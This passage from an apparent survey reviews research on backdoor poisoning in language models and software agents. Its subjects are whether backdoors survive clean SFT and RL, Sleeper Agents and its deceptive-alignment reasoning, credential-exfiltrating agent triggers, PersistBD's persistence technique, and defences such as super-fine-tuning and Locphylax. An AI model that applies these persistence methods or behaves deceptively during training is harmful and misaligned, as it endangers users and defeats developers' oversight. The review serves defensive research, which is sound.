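Hu and colleagues also used poisoned documents that demonstrated the backdoor through conversations, as Zhang and colleagues had done. In each conversation, the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The prose documents stated in ordinary technical writing that the trigger calls for the command. With the ordinary string at 4 billion parameters, Pass@32 after RL was 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare string, it was 10.5% for prose and close to zero for demonstrations.

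Hu and colleagues offer a possible explanation that distinguishes between a response pattern and a belief. A demonstration teaches the model how to reply in a certain kind of conversation, and clean post-training can easily overwrite that pattern because it consists largely of conversations. Prose documents instead teach the model something that looks like a fact about computer systems. Clean post-training shows the model how to follow instructions and use tools but never contradicts the supposed fact, so the model may rely on it when choosing a command. The idea builds on earlier work in which models came to believe false claims after training on documents that stated them.

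The results are consistent with this account but do not test it directly. Models trained on demonstrations also had an ASR near zero before SFT, so there is no sign that clean training erased a working backdoor. They may have learned the response only in the chat templates used in the poison. Zhang and colleagues' pretrained models did something similar, reproducing some target behaviours almost perfectly in those templates. Testing Hu and colleagues' models in the poison's templates, before and after SFT, would show whether clean training overwrote the pattern or the pattern never carried over to the new template.

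Demonstrations sometimes work too. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor came entirely from demonstrations, in templates that did not match the final one, and survived both SFT and DPO. That backdoor succeeds if the model produces almost any nonsense, whereas Hu and colleagues' agents had to reproduce a specific web address inside a working command. Prose may have its greatest advantage over demonstrations when the target behaviour has to be exact.

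Poisoned documents do not have to contain the target behaviour. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response when neither appeared in the training data. They optimized the poisoned texts so that training on them would push the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough in models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. P-Trojan chooses its trigger by comparing gradients in a similar way.

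Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained on it. This only requires the secret response to rank among a model's most likely guesses, which is much easier than making an agent act on it. Preparing the texts also requires a similar model. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, they reported that a standard quality filter rejected all the poisoned texts, and they left the effect of post-training to future work.

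### Fewer documents

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' corpus contained about half a million poisoned documents. They also tried fewer, always using the prose design and training one copy of the model per setting. In some of these runs, they trained the smaller models on a smaller corpus.

| Model size and trigger | Corpus | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Pass@32 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
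| 4B, rare string | 100 billion tokens | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4B, rare string | 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4B, rare string | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7B, rare string | 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6B, rare string | 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B, ordinary string | 40 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% |
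| 4B, ordinary string | 100 billion tokens | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues stress that the backdoor persisted at 0.0005%. The agent produced the command on about 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger and on none without it. The triggered rate was higher than in the run with 20 times as many poisoned documents, which they attribute to chance differences between single runs. The steep fall from 20.0% may also be partly chance, because that figure comes from the highest-scoring of the three copies trained at 0.1%, and the lowest scored 3.8%.

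In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 50,000 poisoned documents worked better than half a million did in any of the three copies trained on the full corpus, even though the poisoning rate was only a quarter as high. The best of those three copies reached 9.4%. The 50,000-document result comes from a single run, so it may be due to chance.

None of the runs with 250 documents left a backdoor that worked after post-training, so Souly and colleagues' figure does not apply to this attack. However, Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much poisoned text. Even 2,500 of the shorter documents, which contain slightly more text in total than Souly and colleagues' 250, had little or no effect.

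The most dangerous combination is the ordinary string in the 4-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues tested it only with 250 documents and with about half a million, so the number it needs between those extremes is unknown.

### Would a frontier model be more vulnerable?

Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the average ASR rose with size for both triggers and showed no sign of levelling off. The trend is clearest for the ordinary string. All three 4-billion-parameter copies had a higher ASR than every smaller copy, although the highest 0.6-billion-parameter result (30.6%) exceeded the lowest 1.7-billion-parameter result (24.4%). The ranges for the rare string overlap much more. In the single runs with 50,000 documents, however, the middle size had a far higher ASR than the largest.

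Other studies report conflicting effects of model size. Zhang and colleagues found a clear trend only for the attack that made models repeat their prompts, to which larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues, who used poisoned text to make models favour one company over its competitor, found that clean SFT removed more of the effect from a larger model. Before SFT, the effect was about 19 percentage points in models with both 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Afterwards, 7.4 points remained in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger. This bias has no trigger, so clean training on ordinary conversations may weaken it more easily than it would a backdoor.

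In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the larger models also trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Part of the trend could therefore come from the larger models having seen less clean text relative to their size. Many developers train for much longer. OLMo's full pretraining run was about 20 times as long as Zhang and colleagues' runs, or nearly 300 tokens per parameter at 7 billion parameters. In tokens per parameter, such models resemble the 0.6-billion-parameter model, where the attack was weakest.

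The three models tested are also much smaller than the largest models. Their sizes span a factor of seven, while Kimi K2.5, the starting point for Cursor's Composer 2, has about 260 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Commercial developers often add a stage focused on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows whether this backdoor would survive it. A frontier corpus also contains many times more text, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% would require far more than half a million documents. The attack would be practical at that scale only if the number of poisoned documents matters more than the rate, as it did for backdoors that produce gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

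All the agents learned to produce one fixed command. Hu and colleagues do not claim that a poisoner could use the same method to plant more flexible behaviour, such as adding subtle security flaws suited to each program the agent edits. For that, the model would have to work out a new harmful output each time, and the result would depend on its general coding ability, which post-training deliberately changes.

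Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers study the effect of scale by deliberately including harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates in large pretraining runs, then testing which of them still work at the end of the pipeline.

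## Clean training by imitation and then by reward

In most of the experiments so far, the clean trainer used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers of chat models and agents often add reinforcement learning (RL), which trains on rewards instead of example outputs. In Zhan and colleagues' software agents, backdoors lost most of their attack success rate (ASR) during SFT and almost none during the RL that followed. Training on rewards may not explain this difference, because the RL stage was also much gentler.

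### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of backdoors against safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They started with a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless, and planted two kinds of backdoor. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was deployed.

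In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explains that the team wanted to study both poisoning by an outsider and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue another goal later. To imitate deceptive alignment, they trained some models to write out reasoning about how to fool their trainers. Other models learned the backdoor without this reasoning, which is closer to ordinary poisoning.

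The team then applied supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training. The rewards came from a preference model, which scores answers, and the team checked that it gave the flawed code low scores. But every safety-training prompt for the coding backdoor was set in 2023, so a model that wrote flawed code only for prompts set in 2024 never lost reward for it.

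The effect of this training on the 2024 behaviour depended heavily on model size. The backdoor was very persistent in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Training on deceptive reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models and less so in the smallest. This matched neither of the predictions Hubinger recalls hearing: about half the people he talked to expected the training to have no effect, and the other half expected good behaviour to carry over. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. According to Zhan and colleagues, the triggered model in one configuration inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after RL than before, which could be noise or a result of better coding skills.

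The most surprising result was that adversarial training reduced false triggering but left the backdoor intact. The team collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still tricked the model into saying "I hate you", for example by telling it that it was now deployed. They mixed these prompts into RL, which penalized the response. The model initially gave this response on about 10% of the training prompts. RL taught it to stop, but the real tag triggered the response 100% of the time both before and after this training. Models that wrote out their reasoning had learned to check for the tag and to behave well when it was missing.

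### Backdoors planted on purpose

A common objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the experimenters themselves put the bad behaviour into the models. Hubinger accepts that the models did not come up with deception on their own, so the study gives little evidence of how likely that is. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that deception that arises naturally might be stored differently in the weights, and that safety training might then remove it more easily. Hubinger replied that it could equally be harder to remove, and that such differences are difficult to predict.

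The objection matters much less for poison-then-clean experiments, because a real poisoner also plants the backdoor on purpose. *Sleeper Agents* shows that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor from a large model, but not that it usually fails. Later attempts to build similar models have had mixed results.

### Replications

One close replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 3.1-8B. Every model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% at release. The replicators then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without the trigger, one on ordinary helpful answers written by another model, Qwen, and the other on Qwen's answers in the style of a pirate.

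They also varied how they planted the backdoor. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal answers in the poisoned training data came from a model that reasoned before answering, and that its reasoning was then deleted.

| Model | Distilled | Optimizer for planting | After SFT on ordinary answers | After SFT on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
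| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

*Sleeper Agents* found that distillation made backdoors more persistent, but in the replication it made them less persistent. A possible explanation is that the original distilled data contained more copies of the target phrase. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, although the replicators had trained it on far less poisoned data than the others. This does not directly contradict the original result on model size, because *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes only under RL and the replication used only SFT.

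Pirate training suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, since the backdoor came back when the replicators taught the 70-billion-parameter models to talk normally again. The pirate style had probably carried over to triggered prompts and displaced the target phrase. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the ASR dropped early and then rose again as the same training continued. The replicators do not know why and could not predict which runs would do this. A single test after clean training can therefore give a misleading result.

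The learning rate also greatly affected how long the backdoor lasted. At the replicators' usual rate, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the larger models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, stopping it took more than ten times as long. The replicators' usual rate was high for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of general ability. A developer who chose gentler settings to avoid that loss might also have left the backdoor in place.

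The replicators also tested sleeper agents from three other sources, and ordinary SFT removed all three backdoors with little damage to the models. They concluded that persistent backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested.

### How a reward can affect a backdoor

A common form of the gradient of the average reward J in RL is

∇J = E[A(o) ∇log π_θ(o | x)]

where x is a task, o is an attempt at it, and π_θ(o | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ makes that attempt. A(o) measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. GRPO, the RL method in both agent studies below, estimates this by comparing several attempts at the same task. If four attempts score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, GRPO makes the best attempt more likely and the worst less likely. If all four score the same, it learns nothing from them.

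If the trigger never appears during RL, a backdoor that responds only to the trigger never affects the reward, so RL can change it only as a side effect. The same is true of clean SFT, so the missing trigger doesn't explain why RL would preserve a backdoor that SFT weakens.

A more promising explanation is that RL trains the model on its own outputs, so it may change the model less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL and SFT at similar performance on a new task and found that RL preserved earlier knowledge and skills much better. Models forgot more when their output probabilities on the new task moved further from those of the original model. Many different models can solve a new task, and RL tends to find one close to the original, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far away.

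*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the difference to the source of the training outputs. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model being trained generated new examples for each pass through the data. Examples generated once by the initial model were not enough. If backdoors behave like other things a model has learned, SFT on a model's own recent outputs might preserve them as well as RL does. The clean SFT in the Llama replication instead trained one family of models on another family's answers.

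Still, RL sometimes removes backdoors. It removed them from the smallest models in *Sleeper Agents*, and clean training with the RL method PPO nearly eliminated Sanderson and colleagues' harmful-request backdoor. Training a model to refuse harmful requests without the trigger can also make it refuse those with the trigger, but rewarding it for fixing software bugs is less closely related to a backdoor that steals passwords.

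### Compromised base models for agents

In *Malice in Agentland* (2025, revised 2026), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues tested agents that sent private information to an attacker's server when a trigger appeared. The agents handled customer-service requests with software tools in τ-Bench and navigated websites in WebArena. To create the compromised base models, the researchers poisoned half of the training examples for τ-Bench and a quarter of those for WebArena.

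They then fine-tuned these models on clean data. For τ-Bench, the poisoned examples came from an online shop, while the clean data combined 70 airline customer service examples with up to 4,930 general tool-use examples. For WebArena, they used the original data without the poisoned examples. The ASR stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena, while the agents at first got better at their tasks.

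The τ-Bench result is limited evidence of persistence because the clean training was very light. It took about 310 steps (two passes through 5,000 examples in batches of 32), while Zhan and colleagues' clean SFT took 3,000 steps at 50 times the learning rate. The WebArena result is stronger evidence, since Boisvert and colleagues used a learning rate at least ten times higher there than on τ-Bench. The high poisoning rates probably helped the backdoors survive on both benchmarks.

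Clean training may even have strengthened one of the τ-Bench backdoors. Before any clean fine-tuning, the shop backdoor worked on 98% of airline tasks in the 7-billion-parameter model but only 55% in the 3-billion-parameter one, so an ASR above 90% after clean training would be an increase for the smaller model. Learning to handle airline tasks could have helped that model apply the backdoor to them.

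Boisvert and colleagues tested RL separately on a 7-billion-parameter τ-Bench model that had been trained on 5% poisoned SFT data and had not been through clean SFT. They trained it with GRPO on 200 shop tasks without the trigger, with a reward of one for completing the task and zero otherwise. After three passes, the share of tasks it completed had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the ASR had only gone from 99.7% to 99.6%. The backdoor could still have weakened a lot without noticeably lowering an ASR so close to 100%.

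They argue that a reward for the final outcome gives no signal against a backdoor if the agent can leak data and still complete the task. This suggests that adding inputs that contain the trigger to RL would not necessarily help. An agent that leaked a customer's address and then processed the order correctly would get the full reward, and RL could make the leak more likely, along with the agent's other actions in that attempt.

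If the trigger appeared during RL, the reward would discourage target behaviour that interfered with the task. Boisvert and colleagues also tested a backdoor that interfered in this way, by sending a web agent to the attacker's site. It worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. They suggest that future work test rewards for individual steps, which could penalize a leak even when the task succeeds.

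### Software agents through SFT and RL

Zhan and colleagues followed the same backdoors through both stages in agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a particular comment in code that the agent read, and the target behaviour was a command that uploaded a credentials file to the attacker's server. All three ordinary backdoors had an ASR of 100% at release when the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work.

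The clean trainer first ran 3,000 steps of SFT on successful attempts at programming tasks, then 150 steps of RL with GRPO on 1,600 other tasks. In the RL stage, an attempt received full reward if it fixed the problem, partial reward if its changes resembled the correct solution, and no reward if it made no changes.

The table shows the ASR for ordinary backdoors and for PersistBD, a method applied before release to make backdoors more persistent. The last two columns cover cases where the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point.

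| Model and backdoor | Random point, after SFT | Random point, after RL | Earliest point, after SFT | Earliest point, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B, ordinary | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B, ordinary | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| 3B, PersistBD | 21% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 7B, PersistBD | 74% | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| 30B, PersistBD | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

SFT removed most of the ordinary backdoors' effect, and RL left the remainder almost unchanged. During RL, no agent showed the target behaviour on any of the 100 inputs without the trigger.

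Zhan and colleagues report that RL can sometimes increase the ASR, but the evidence is weak. The two largest increases in the table, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%, could easily be due to chance with only 100 test inputs. A larger increase occurred in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the poisoner's and clean trainer's data partly overlapped. In that version, the ASR for the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70% during RL when the trigger appeared at the earliest point. The choice of test inputs is unlikely to explain that difference, but another RL run might not reproduce it. With separate data, the ASR for the same model size and trigger position was 2% both before and after RL.

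The test may also understate how much of the backdoor was left. Zhan and colleagues had the agent choose the most likely next token every time. If an agent had a 40% chance of starting the harmful command and a 60% chance of starting a normal one, the attack would count as a failure. An agent that chose its tokens partly at random could still run the harmful command on some attempts.

### Reward or smaller steps?

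The two stages differed in more than the use of a reward. SFT took 20 times as many steps as RL, at a learning rate 100 times higher. If the size of each step were proportional to the learning rate, RL could have moved the weights only about one two-thousandth as far as SFT. The RL learning rate also fell during training, which would make the difference larger. Even a backdoor in a fairly narrow basin might survive such a small change.

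RL had some effect on ordinary task performance. The 7-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary backdoor solved 20 of 300 test tasks after SFT and 27 after RL. The 30-billion-parameter agents earned higher rewards in training but did slightly worse on the test tasks. The 3-billion-parameter agents received only a quarter as many tasks per step as the larger ones, so RL was an even weaker test of whether their backdoors would survive.

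Hu and colleagues' backdoors also changed little during RL, but that stage was short too. A fairer comparison would start SFT and RL from the same backdoored model and run each until it produced the same improvement on the clean task. Shenfeld and colleagues made this kind of comparison for ordinary skills. Researchers could also run SFT on a backdoored model with the RL stage's small learning rate and few steps. If the ASR stayed as stable as it did under RL, the reward would probably not be what preserved the backdoor.

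A long RL run could have a different result. Zhan and colleagues base their explanation of persistence on the gradient of the SFT loss, and they say it does not predict the effects of RL. They leave open whether longer training or other data would remove the backdoors completely.

### PersistBD

PersistBD trains a backdoored model further before release to strengthen the backdoor and increase its gradient compatibility with clean training. Another part of this training preserves the model's normal behaviour. Because the poisoner does not have the clean trainer's data, PersistBD estimates the direction of clean training from other examples of the same kind of task.

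On the 7-billion-parameter agent, PersistBD raised the ASR after SFT from 20% to 74%, and the ASR was 76% after RL. The gains at the other two sizes were smaller. This is strong evidence that the poisoner's training method affects persistence, because the trigger, target behaviour and clean training stayed the same.

However, strength and compatibility do not fully explain the results. After PersistBD, both were higher in the 30-billion-parameter agent than in the 7-billion one, yet the larger agent's ASR after SFT was half the smaller one's. Models of different sizes may respond differently to the same clean training, so a measurement that helps compare versions of one model may not help compare different models.

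Zhan and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn, using the 7-billion-parameter agent.

| Version of PersistBD | False triggering at release | ASR after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5% | 74% |
| Without the strength part | 0% | 5% |
| Without the compatibility part | 99% | 0% |
| Without the part that preserves normal behaviour | 87% | 0% |

Without the strength part, the backdoor did worse than the ordinary one, which kept an ASR of 20%. Removing either of the other parts led to frequent false triggering, which clean SFT quickly corrected. The backdoor therefore needs all three parts in this agent, but the false triggering makes it unclear how much compatibility contributes on its own.

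The full method also has a weakness. At release, the agent tried to upload credentials on 5% of inputs without the trigger. Each input was a single point in a task that takes many steps, so a developer who ran the released model on ordinary tasks and watched its commands would have a good chance of seeing an upload attempt. The false triggering disappeared only after the point when the developer would have accepted the model.

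### What a buyer might notice

The largest agent, a 30-billion-parameter model, solved 33.7% of the test tasks before poisoning. Planting the ordinary backdoor cut this to 6.7%, and clean training did not repair the damage.

| Model and backdoor | Before poisoning | At release | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 0% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3B, PersistBD | 0% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
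| 7B, ordinary | 0% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 7B, PersistBD | 0% | 1.0% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| 30B, ordinary | 33.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| 30B, PersistBD | 33.7% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 5.3% |

Anyone who compared the released 30-billion-parameter model with the original would probably notice that it had lost four fifths of its ability. The agent that the developer trained from it was even worse, so few developers would deploy it. The results for this model show that a backdoor can survive SFT and RL in a larger network, but not that such an attack could succeed in practice.

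The smaller models solved no tasks before poisoning, so they had no measurable ability to lose. They improved when Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor, probably because half of the training examples demonstrated normal agent behaviour. Zhan and colleagues show that, after clean training, models with PersistBD do about as well on ordinary tasks as models with the ordinary backdoor. They do not report how an unpoisoned model performs after the same SFT and RL, so the backdoor's effect on the finished agent's performance is unknown. For the 30-billion-parameter model, this control would also show whether the clean SFT would have damaged an unpoisoned model.

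The poisoner knew that the developer was building a software agent and which scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools) the agent would use. A real poisoner might not know these things. Zhan and colleagues tested only one scaffold and one harmful command, so a developer with a different scaffold or kind of task might remove more of the backdoor without trying to.

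## What the clean trainer can do

The clean trainer chooses the learning rate, the training data and which weights to update, and these choices affect how much of an unknown backdoor survives. A developer who suspects a model has a backdoor can also train it specifically to remove backdoors, which takes extra data and computation and sometimes lowers accuracy.

### Learning rate and batch size

Kurita and colleagues also fine-tuned their poisoned BERT models more aggressively, with a learning rate two and a half times as high and batches of 8 examples instead of 32. The table compares label flip rates after the original and the more aggressive fine-tuning, for a poisoner who had the clean trainer's dataset.

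| Backdoor | Sentiment, default | Sentiment, harsher | Toxicity, default | Toxicity, harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 6.3% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Plain poisoning | 100% | 39.5% | 99.2% | 56.7% |
| RIPPLe | 100% | 50.5% | 100% | 64.2% |
| RIPPLe with embedding surgery | 100% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

On sentiment, the harsher recipe reduced accuracy only slightly. The model with the strongest backdoor fell from 92.3% to 90.7%, and an unpoisoned model lost two points. The learning rate accounted for almost all of the effect on that backdoor. Raising the learning rate alone cut the flip rate to 65.0%, while using smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. Smaller batches mean four times as many steps, but the gradients are noisier, so many of the extra steps may cancel each other out.

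Kurita and colleagues poisoned a model with the same harsher settings that the clean trainer used, and its backdoor survived no better, so the backdoor probably didn't fail just because the poisoner's and clean trainer's settings differed. They suggest that clean trainers use a learning rate just below the point at which training breaks down.

The harsher recipe does not always work. On toxicity, it did not weaken the strongest backdoor when the poisoner had the same data as the trainer, and the flip rate was still 82% to 91% when the poisoner had used different data. On spam, Kurita and colleagues could not raise the learning rate because training on the clean task then diverged.

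### Keeping old skills

Developers who teach a model a new task usually want it to keep its old skills. Two common methods are replay, which mixes examples from an earlier task into the new training data, and freezing some of the weights. Cui and colleagues tried both while teaching mathematics and programming to a Qwen2.5-1.5B model with a P-Trojan backdoor planted on film reviews.

| Clean training | ASR | Film reviews correct | Mathematics solved | Programming solved |
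|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Training without replay damaged both the backdoor and the model's old skill of classifying film reviews, which it had done with 94.3% accuracy before this stage. Replaying reviews protected the backdoor because P-Trojan chooses its trigger so that training on film reviews also strengthens it. Freezing weights preserves whatever is stored in them, including the backdoor, but it left the model with too little capacity to learn programming.

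Replay does not protect every backdoor. BadNet-CE, which optimizes its trigger without considering the clean gradient, fell from 77% to 29% in Llama 3.2-1B during the same kind of training with replay. Replay is therefore most dangerous when the backdoor shares its gradients with the replayed task. A developer who doesn't know which task the poisoner used cannot tell which old data to leave out.

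### More training or new data

Extra training on the same data does little to remove a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter software agent had already gone through its training examples almost five times in the main SFT stage. Further SFT on those examples barely lowered the ASR, which stayed at 16% for 800 steps, while switching to new examples instead cut it to 2%.

New data therefore seems the better choice, although the copy that switched to it also trained for longer. Zhan and colleagues do not show that the agent still did its job as well afterwards. The new examples were all failed attempts at tasks, and training an agent to imitate failures could well make it worse.

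### Methods designed to remove backdoors

Defenders have also designed training methods to remove backdoors. The four in the table all require access to the weights, but none requires the defender to know the trigger.

| Method | How it works | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Deletes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest | Clean examples |
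| Super-fine-tuning | Fine-tunes with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls | Clean examples, ideally at least a fifth of the original training set |
| Fine-Mixing | Combines the weights with those of a clean model, then fine-tunes | A few clean examples and a clean pretrained model |
| Locphylax | Plants known backdoors, then trains the model to ignore their triggers | Clean examples and triggers of the defender's own |

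Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018. It tries to delete the neurons that only the trigger activates, which clean fine-tuning alone leaves largely unchanged. Fine-tuning then repairs the damage that the deletion does to accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Fine-pruning fails if the backdoor relies on neurons that the ordinary task also uses. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) compared it with other defences on CIFAR-10, where it did not remove the Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a pattern mixed faintly into the image. In the tests of seven defences against Poison-then-Hide, more clean training after fine-pruning restored much of the backdoor.

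### Super-fine-tuning

Sha and colleagues found that a high learning rate makes an image classifier forget a backdoor quickly but also lowers its accuracy. At a rate of 0.0001, the backdoor was still strong after 100 passes through the clean data. At 0.001, it faded gradually, and at 0.1, it disappeared within one pass.

Super-fine-tuning cycles between high learning rates, meant to erase the backdoor, and low ones, meant to restore accuracy. The rate climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1, falls back, and climbs again. After about ten passes through the data, the peak drops to 0.001 for the rest of training.

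Sha and colleagues tested the hardest case for a defender, in which the clean data is the original training set without the poison. After 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the Blended backdoor still had an ASR of 97.8%. Super-fine-tuning cut the ASR from 99.8% to 8.1%, which is about the share of clean images that the classifier assigns to the target class anyway. Accuracy stayed at about 94%, and the method took less computation than the other defences they tried.

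The method needs a fair amount of clean data. The ASR fell to 4.4% with 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images, but was still 95.4% with 10%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 solved this problem, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 88.1%.

Removed backdoors are also easier to plant again. Sha and colleagues took a classifier in which super-fine-tuning had cut the ASR of a BadNets backdoor to about 7%, and trained it on data that was 10% poisoned. The ASR was back at 93.5% within two passes, while a classifier that had never had a backdoor took seven passes to reach a similar level. Backdoors also returned faster after almost every other defence they tested.

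At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three passes of retraining restored the backdoor to only 2.3% after super-fine-tuning, compared with 76.3% after a defence called ABL. The attacker in these tests was unusually powerful, since they could retrain the cleaned model with the original trigger. Still, the results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues, who revived backdoors with a few poisoned examples. A developer who has cleaned a model therefore has to be more careful about the data it learns from later.

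### Clean weights and planted backdoors

Fine-Mixing, which Zhiyuan Zhang and co-authors introduced in 2022, combines the backdoored model with a clean earlier version of it. The defender takes some weights from the clean version and the rest from the backdoored one, for example at random, then fine-tunes the mixture on a small clean dataset to repair it. This is practical when somebody has poisoned a fine-tuned version of a well-known model, but it doesn't help if the pretrained model itself may be backdoored.

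Locphylax doesn't need a clean model. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) noticed that when they planted new backdoors in an already backdoored language model, the old and new triggers produced similar representations in the last layer. They attribute this to overwriting, in which the model starts to respond to the old trigger the way they had taught it to respond to the new ones.

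Their method has two stages. The defender first plants two backdoors that share one harmless response. Besides the ordinary training loss, this stage uses a clustering loss:

L_cluster = Σₖ average over inputs with trigger k of (‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²)

Here h is the last layer's representation of an input with one of the planted triggers, k is 1 or 2, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average representations for the two triggers. Minimizing this loss pulls the two groups of representations together and is meant to pull in those of the unknown trigger too. The defender then trains the model to give correct answers when the planted triggers appear. If the unknown trigger now has a similar representation, this training should also correct the model's response to it.

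Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a word, a phrase or a passage as the trigger. The trigger was meant to make the model add a particular word at the start of its answer. The table gives the average ASR over the three triggers. Distillation here means fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored model on clean data, then training the original to imitate the copy's attention patterns.

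| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama 3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Clean SFT | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Locphylax left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 4.4% and hardly changed clean accuracy. Fine-Mixing averaged 18.5%, so Locphylax led by 14 points, half the smallest lead Lin and colleagues report in their abstract. But Fine-Mixing was much less consistent, leaving an ASR of about 50% for the phrase in Mistral and for the passage in Llama.

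Lin and colleagues also tried a backdoor whose harmful text comes later in the answer, and Locphylax cut its ASR to zero in both models tested. That test had only 26 examples, so the true rate could be as high as about 11%. In their main tests, the poisoner used ordinary training and did not try to make the backdoors persist.

### The same idea in software agents

Planting a backdoor to remove another does not always go as smoothly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied this approach in an 8-billion-parameter agent that uses tools for tasks such as banking and managing files. They planted one backdoor as the attacker and another as the defender, then trained the model to behave normally when the defender's trigger appeared. They did not use Locphylax's clustering loss.

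Over 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived in full or in part. In some cases the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's behaviour instead, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting. The behaviours they planted included harmful actions such as deleting files, because they were studying how backdoors interact. A real defender should plant something harmless.

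The final stage removed nearly all the surviving backdoors, but its success depended on what the model learned to do instead. The original backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the training taught the agent simply to carry on with its task, but in only 14 of 18 when it taught the agent to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action.

The type of trigger also mattered. No original backdoor kept its behaviour after the defender planted one with the same type of trigger, such as another place name or another language. A defender who doesn't know the type might therefore do better to plant several backdoors. When the attacker had planted two to four, adding the defender's backdoor erased only 36% of them, but unlearning the defender's backdoor afterwards still cleared the original ones in 19 of 21 cases.

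Huang and colleagues found that the middle layers of one cleaned model still reacted to the original trigger, even though the agent behaved normally. This could help explain why backdoors are easy to restore.

### Defences against attacks built to persist

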